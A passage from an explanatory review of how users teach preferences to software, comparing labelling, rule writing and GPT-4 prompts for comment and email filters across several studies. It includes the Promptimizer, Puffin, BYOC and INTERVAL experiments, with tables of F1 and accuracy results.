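The times in the studies of photographs and textbook passages include questionnaires and, for some participants, a simulated wait while the program updated, so the judgements took less time than these figures. The last figure includes reading and sorting the emails. Even so, it clearly takes several times as long to explain a decision as to rate one.

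Suppose a rating takes Alice five seconds and a reason takes a minute. The reason saves her time only if it replaces more than 12 ratings. If only 55% of reasons are usable, as in the income study, a usable one has to replace about 22. In general, a reason is worth giving if

*p* × *S* × *r* > *t*

where *p* is the chance that the program can use the reason, *S* is the number of ratings a usable reason saves, *r* is the time per rating and *t* is the time per reason.

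A good reason can save far more than 22 ratings. The earlier figure of 140 ratings assumed a rule over ten yes/no attributes. If Alice says that only three of them matter, the number of possible rules falls from 59,049 to 27, and 63 ratings are enough. Her one-minute explanation saves 77 ratings, or more than six minutes of rating. At five ratings a day, it also saves 15 days, which probably matters more to her.

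A mistaken reason can be worse than no reason. If Alice leaves out an attribute that affects her decisions, the program will never learn the right rule, however many ratings she adds. It is safer for the program to try the three attributes first and bring back the others if it keeps making mistakes. Similarly, in the email study, suggestions did harm when used as fixed constraints but helped when used as a second opinion.

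In the explanatory debugging study, adjusting words took people longer per action than labelling alone, but each action helped the classifier about twice as much, so it improved about 20% more per minute. Such a small advantage could easily disappear for somebody who finds adjusting words tiring.

A designer can improve the balance by making reasons quicker to give. After Alice marks the decision to refuse Bob as wrong, the phone could offer four buttons, labelled "who asked", "the time", "where I was" and "something else". The tap might take another five seconds, so it would be worthwhile if it saved more than one rating. If she taps "something else", the phone's records may be missing something important, so the phone could then ask her to explain in a sentence.

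## Rating examples, writing rules and writing prompts compared

Alice could teach her phone by marking cases, writing rules or describing what she wants in plain English. A designer choosing between these methods needs to know what each achieves for the same effort. Wang and colleagues compared them in the comment-filter experiment described earlier. Each of the 37 participants built one filter by labelling comments, one by writing rules and one by writing prompts.

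### Three filters, 15 minutes each

Participants imagined they had made popular videos about gun control and wanted to remove unwanted comments. The comments came from three videos by *The Young Turks*, a left-leaning online news show. The researchers selected the comments so that nearly half were toxic according to an automatic score. After labelling the 100 comments in the answer key, each participant used the three methods in random order. For each method, they had five minutes to practise and 15 minutes to build a filter, not counting time spent waiting for the computer.

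In the labelling method, a program represented each comment's meaning as a list of numbers and trained a naive Bayes classifier on the participant's labels. It used active learning to choose which comments to show next.

To write rules, participants listed phrases, and the filter removed any comment containing one of them. A rule could also require the comment to contain a phrase from a second list, or exempt comments containing a phrase from a third. The tool suggested similar phrases and recognized variant spellings, such as "coooool" for "cool".

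For the prompt method, participants described a kind of comment they wanted to remove, with optional examples, and GPT-4 decided which comments matched. They could write several prompts, and GPT-4 checked comments against each one separately, so the tool could show which prompt had removed a comment. In a pilot, the researchers had combined all of a user's prompts into one query, but the model skipped some comments and sometimes failed to apply a prompt at all, which is another reason to check prompts separately.

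### What a higher F1 means

Wang and colleagues focused on F1, the combination of precision and recall that Kulesza and colleagues also used. For a comment filter, F1 equals twice the number of correct removals, divided by the sum of the number of comments the filter removed and the number it should have removed. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. Suppose a user wants to remove 35 of 100 comments, and her filter removes one of those 35 and nothing else. Its precision is perfect, but its F1 is 2/(1 + 35), or about 0.06.

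The table shows the average differences after 15 minutes. An asterisk marks the statistically significant ones.

| | Prompts minus labels | Prompts minus rules | Rules minus labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.003 | 0.001 | −0.004 |
| Precision | 0.074 | −0.023 | 0.097* |
| Recall | 0.205* | 0.232* | −0.027 |
| F1 | 0.141* | 0.105* | 0.036 |

Prompts had the best F1 because they caught more of the unwanted comments, but they were no more accurate than the other methods. Two invented filters show how this can happen. They roughly reproduce the differences between prompts and rules for a user who wants to remove 35 of 100 comments.

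| | Rule filter | Prompt filter |
|---|---|---|
| Comments correctly removed | 14 | 22 |
| Comments wrongly removed | 11 | 19 |
| Unwanted comments left in place | 21 | 13 |
| Total mistakes | 32 | 32 |
| Precision | 56% | 54% |
| Recall | 40% | 63% |
| F1 | 0.47 | 0.58 |

The prompt filter removes eight more unwanted comments, but also eight more that the user wanted to keep. It is the better filter only if seeing an unwanted comment bothers her more than losing a good one. Participants disagreed about which was worse. One said that letting unwanted comments through was far worse than losing a few others, because there was always more to read. Another preferred to see even comments that frustrated him, because he wanted to avoid an echo chamber.

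F1 also excludes the comments a filter correctly keeps. A filter that removed all 100 comments would have an F1 of 0.52, higher than the rule filter's. The lead of 0.105 therefore shows that prompts were better at finding unwanted comments, but not that most users would be happier with the result.

### Fast progress, then a plateau

On average, prompts reached 95% of their best F1 within five minutes. They led rules by 0.155 at five minutes, 0.133 at ten and 0.105 at 15, with the gap shrinking because participants kept adding useful phrases to their rules. At the same rate, rules would have caught up after about 20 more minutes, though they might have stopped improving before then. The lead over labels fell only slightly, from 0.159 at five minutes to 0.141 at the end.

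Participants found it hard to make any of the filters more precise. With rules and prompts, they tended to add new kinds of unwanted comment instead of narrowing their existing descriptions, which took more thought. Recall therefore rose while precision stayed level or fell slightly.

When participants tried to refine a prompt, they often couldn't tell what the model had misunderstood. One participant's filter removed the comment "Jessica is the best", apparently because of a prompt about harmful descriptions. Another pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt as an example, but the filter still didn't remove it. Others had trouble explaining the difference between a mild insult and a serious one, or between a threat and a comment that just contained the word "shoot".

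Many participants used the other two methods within their prompts. Some pasted in comments that the filter got wrong, which amounts to labelling, and four people included more than five examples. Others listed insults, as they would for a rule, hoping the model would recognize variant spellings without removing anything else.

### Which preferences suited which method

Labelling worked best for people who could recognise unwanted comments but could not describe what they objected to. One participant trusted the program to find a pattern more than she trusted herself, because she lacked time and experience. Participants rated labelling as less mentally demanding and less frustrating than the other methods. They labelled about 133 comments in 15 minutes, or about one every seven seconds.

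Labelling examples frustrated people who already knew what they wanted. One participant wanted to remove calls for violence but could not find any to label. Another worried that if all the comments he removed happened to mention Texas, the program would learn to remove comments about Texas.

Prompts were easiest for preferences that were clear but general, such as removing hate speech. One participant said a rule might need a thousand words, while he could write a ten-word prompt and the model would infer the rest. Rules also worked badly when a preference depended on how ideas were related. A participant who wanted to remove personal attacks on organizations made one list of attacks and another of organizations, but a comment can contain terms from both lists without attacking the organization.

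Rules worked well for specific topics and events. Someone distressed by news of a bombing could block a few relevant words and be fairly sure what the filter would do, while a prompt might also remove comments on similar subjects. Some participants preferred rules because they were predictable, even though they thought prompts caught more.

Alice probably has preferences of all three kinds. She could write a rule that blocks her former partner, say in a prompt that people may see her location when they are on their way to meet her, and rate decisions about acquaintances who make her uneasy for reasons she can't explain.

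When participants ranked the three methods for use in real life, no method ranked significantly higher than another. Those who did not want to read many offensive comments had a reason to choose prompts, since participants reviewed an average of 53 comments with that method, compared with 127 for rules and 133 for labelling.

### What the experiment leaves open

The participants were students at two American universities, mostly undergraduates, and the comments were all in English and about one political topic. Everyone labelled the answer key before building a filter, so even the rule writers had seen 100 typical comments, unlike someone writing rules for a new phone. Criteria drift could also have made some of their labels out of date by the end of the session.

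The experiment also used a different kind of program for each method. A simple classifier learned from the labels, while GPT-4, whose training had already covered a great deal about insults and politics, applied the prompts. Some of the advantage of prompts may therefore come from the model rather than from participants' instructions. Giving GPT-4 the same labels as examples would have separated the effect of the model from the effect of the method.

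The experiment did not test rating a system's decisions, because the labelling tool hid the program's guesses. In the rule and prompt conditions, participants could see the filter's decisions and look for mistakes, but they had to work out the correction themselves.

### Steering a prompt by its mistakes

Three of the same researchers then built a tool that suggests corrections. *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) compares this tool with automatic prompt optimization, in which a language model examines a sample of a prompt's mistakes, diagnoses the problem and rewrites the prompt. The optimizer tries several versions and keeps those whose results best match the user's labels.

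In each round of Promptimizer, the user can pick a mistake and explain why it is wrong, choose from a list of problems that several mistakes share, or edit the description herself. After she picks a mistake or a problem, the program proposes small changes, such as a new criterion for what to catch or leave alone, and she decides which to accept. This is close to user-controllable policy learning, but with a prompt instead of formal rules.

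In a laboratory test, eight students built a filter for political hate speech and eight built one to find comments about cultural experiences of food. Each student labelled 20 comments to build the first version, 80 to find mistakes and 100 for the final test. The student used Promptimizer to steer three rounds of changes, and the automatic method made three rounds of its own from the same starting filter.

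| | Starting filter | Three automatic rounds | Three rounds steered by the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.711 | 0.732 | 0.717 |
| Recall | 0.507 | 0.598 | 0.599 |
| F1 | 0.570 | 0.630 | 0.638 |

(The paper lists these F1 values as accuracy and gives higher figures, up to 0.756, as F1. The two columns are almost certainly swapped. F1 can never exceed the ordinary average of precision and recall, which is at most 0.665 here.)

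The students' guidance made almost no difference to the test results. As in the earlier experiment, recall improved and precision barely moved. All 16 students still preferred to steer the changes, even though they found it fairly demanding. They also thought steering had improved the filter more, and found its changes easier to understand. They knew which version they had worked on, so pride in their own effort may have influenced these ratings. The researchers also suggest that students may have fixed the mistakes they cared about most, which the test would not show because it counts all mistakes equally.

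Some students had little to contribute because they were only imagining they managed a channel. Several just corrected the first mistake they saw. But steering let people change their minds. One student realized he had labelled some comments wrongly and revised his labels, while the automatic method kept using the old ones.

In WeBuildAI, the project on distributing donated food, each participant built one model from pairwise choices and another from explicit weights, then chose between them. This choice tests which policy a person recognizes as her own, and that may not be the policy that best matches her labels.

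### Three weeks with real comments

Wang and colleagues also put Promptimizer into a tool called Puffin, which ten YouTube creators used on their own channels for three weeks. Of the 41 filters they made, 23 were for unwanted comments, such as spam and personal attacks, and 18 were for comments they wanted to read, such as ideas for new videos. One creator, whose channel covers natural disasters, built a filter for conspiracy theories and political agendas. He thought he knew what he wanted to catch, but when he labelled examples he discovered that his preferences were not very clear.

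The creators wanted more control over filters that removed comments from their public channels, but cared more about convenience for filters that only collected comments for them to read. Six of the ten were interested in continuing to use Puffin. Most of the others had so few comments that they could read them all.

These results do not show how much feedback creators would give unprompted. The researchers paid them $100 each and asked them to create at least one filter a week, review its decisions every other day and revise their filters at least three times a week. The study also had no comparison group. Puffin's filters could not assess whether a comment was relevant to a video, because the model received only the comment.

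Using the language model for Puffin cost about $20 to $30 per creator per week. Keyword rules cost almost nothing to run, which matters for a channel with thousands of comments.

### Answering questions about one's own email

The comment experiment could not separate the effects of what users said from the effects of the program that used it. *BYOC* ("Build Your Own Classifier"; Bohra, Verkes and colleagues, 2023) came closer by giving the same language model different kinds of information from the same users. The researchers worked at Bardeen, which sells the method as part of its software.

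Thirty people sorted their own emails into important and unimportant. Each began by writing a short description of both categories. For each of ten training emails, the user then answered three questions generated by a language model, such as whether emails about their health were important. The model predicted the email's category and gave its reasoning. The user rated the email by entering the correct category, and could give richer feedback by correcting the reasoning. Finally, the model revised the two descriptions based on what it had learned.

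The researchers tested the results on ten more emails from each person, 300 in total. GPT-4 sorted the emails for every row of the table except the last.

| What the model had to work with | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own descriptions | 66.7% |
| The same, with long emails summarized instead of cut off | 71.0% |
| The above, plus the user's ten labelled emails | 74.7% |
| The above, plus the user's reasons | 74.7% |
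| The above, plus the questions and answers | 76.7% |
| Revised descriptions only, without the examples or answers | 90.0% |
| A smaller model trained on everyone's labels together | 78.3% |

About 64% of the emails in the study were unimportant, so people's own descriptions were hardly better than a filter that called everything unimportant. Users reported that the questions reminded them of kinds of email they had forgotten. This fits the idea that people may know how to decide a case even if they didn't think of it in advance.

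Reasons, questions and answers helped surprisingly little until the model turned them into descriptions. Pasting them into the prompt gained two percentage points over labels alone, or six emails out of 300. The revised descriptions gained another 13 points from the same sessions. In Hyk and Saisubramanian's comparison of CLIPR with GATE, the system that wrote explicit rules also did better than the one that kept the whole conversation. A designer who collects richer feedback should therefore probably summarize it into a policy that the user can read and correct.

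However, the order of the steps in the study favoured the revised descriptions. Users wrote their first descriptions before seeing any training emails, and labelled the test emails after answering 30 questions. If the questions changed what they considered important, the revised descriptions would match their new standards and the originals would not. The comparison with PeopleFinder users' first rules has the same problem. The researchers also recruited participants through direct connections, which may help explain why participants rated the experience 8.6 out of 10.

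A second test shows that writing good descriptions is hard even for a language model. Bohra and colleagues used the method to sort abstracts of academic papers into 11 topics, answering the questions themselves using online sources. Accuracy was 74.8% with descriptions written by GPT-3.5, compared with 65.9% with labelled examples. It fell to 63.2% when the stronger GPT-4 wrote the descriptions, which were longer and overfitted the training examples.

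### Judging cases or judging rules

*Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances* (Karamanolakis, Hsu and Gravano, 2024) studies whether an expert who has time to answer only 100 questions should spend them all on cases or some on rules. It uses six collections of text, including spam messages, film reviews and news stories. The paper's system, INTERVAL, asks the expert to label one text, then proposes a rule that would give that text the same label, which the expert accepts or rejects. For a restaurant review, for example, it has a language model complete the sentence "Overall, the experience is ..." and proposes that reviews for which the model suggests "terrible" are negative.

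An accepted rule labels every text it covers, so one answer can supply hundreds of training examples. Some of these labels will be wrong, and the program accounts for this when it trains the final classifier. The table shows F1 averaged over the six collections. Every method started with 20 labelled texts per category.

| Questions answered | Labels only (best method) | Half labels, half rules |
|---|---|---|
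| 10 | 0.684 | 0.762 |
| 50 | 0.739 | 0.811 |
| 100 | 0.761 | 0.828 |
| 250 | 0.799 | 0.862 |

Ten mixed questions were about as useful as 100 labels, and 50 were better than 250 labels. Judging a rule takes longer than labelling a text, so the researchers also calculated how much longer it could take before the advantage disappeared. The limit averaged about five times as long, ranging from twice as long for sorting questions by type to nine times as long for restaurant reviews. If a label takes five seconds, an expert could on average spend up to 26 seconds on each proposed rule.

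Writing rules from scratch was less clearly worthwhile. Adding between 5 and 73 rules that experts had already written to the initial labels gave an average F1 of 0.768, about the same as adding 100 more labels and no expert rules. The expert rules did better on three of the six collections, and the extra labels did better on the other three. On all six, the rules' accuracy on the texts they covered mattered more than how many texts they covered.

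The researchers tested INTERVAL with simulated experts, which had the correct answer for every text and accepted a rule if it was right often enough. Alice would not have those answers, and might accept a rule just because it sounded sensible. The simulated experts also never made mistakes or changed their standards. The results therefore show how much good judgements about rules help, but not how often people make them.

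The method also needs many unlabelled cases. INTERVAL proposed only rules that covered at least 100 texts, and the smallest collection had more than 1,500. With five location requests a day, a rule that covers a fifth of Alice's requests would take 100 days to cover 100 of them.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Task | What users gave | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, comment filters | 37 students, political comments | Labels, rules or prompts, 15 minutes each | F1 | Prompts ahead of labels by 0.141 and of rules by 0.105 |
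| Wang and colleagues, Promptimizer | 16 students, comments on politics or food | Labels, then three rounds with or without steering | F1 | Steered 0.638, automatic 0.630 |
| Bohra and colleagues | 30 people, their own email | Descriptions, then labels, reasons and answers to questions | Accuracy | Own descriptions 66.7%, with labels 74.7%, revised by the model 90.0% |
| Karamanolakis and colleagues | Simulated experts, six collections of text | 100 labels, or 50 labels and 50 judgements of rules | F1 | Labels 0.761, mixed 0.828 |

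People's written descriptions did well in the comment experiment and badly in the email study, although GPT-4 applied them in both. The difference between the tasks may explain part of this. A model trained on internet text can already recognize insults fairly well, so a short prompt is often enough. Whether an email is important depends on the user's job, family and plans, which she has to explain.

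Time probably mattered too. The students had 15 minutes to test and revise their prompts after labelling 100 comments, while the email users' descriptions were first attempts. The email users' 66.7% is closer to what PeopleFinder's participants achieved with their first rules (59%) than to what people can achieve with practice and a chance to see their mistakes.

The results of PeopleFinder and the comment experiment also seem to conflict. In PeopleFinder, programs that learned from users' verdicts were about 12 percentage points more accurate than users' rules. In the comment experiment, labels and rules were equally accurate. A location request has only a few relevant details, such as who is asking and when, and the same people ask repeatedly, so the most similar past request is a good guide to the next one. Two comments can express the same insult in different words, so a simple classifier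 needs many more labels to learn what they have in common. The comment experiment also gave each method equal time, whereas PeopleFinder's figures exclude the time people spent judging the cases the programs learned from.

The language models in these four studies date from 2023 or earlier. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes like removing "Jessica is the best", and one prompt could easily hold all 133 of a participant's labelled comments. Both labelling and prompting could benefit, so it is hard to predict which would improve more. A better model would still have no information about a preference the user forgot to mention, although it could generate better questions to bring it out.

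A new comparison could have the same people spend 15 minutes each on labelling, rating, rule writing and prompt writing, give the results to one current model, and test the four resulting policies on cases that arrive a week later. This would show how much of the lead in the comment experiment came from GPT-4. It would also measure how much better or worse ratings work than labels when the user can see the system's decision.
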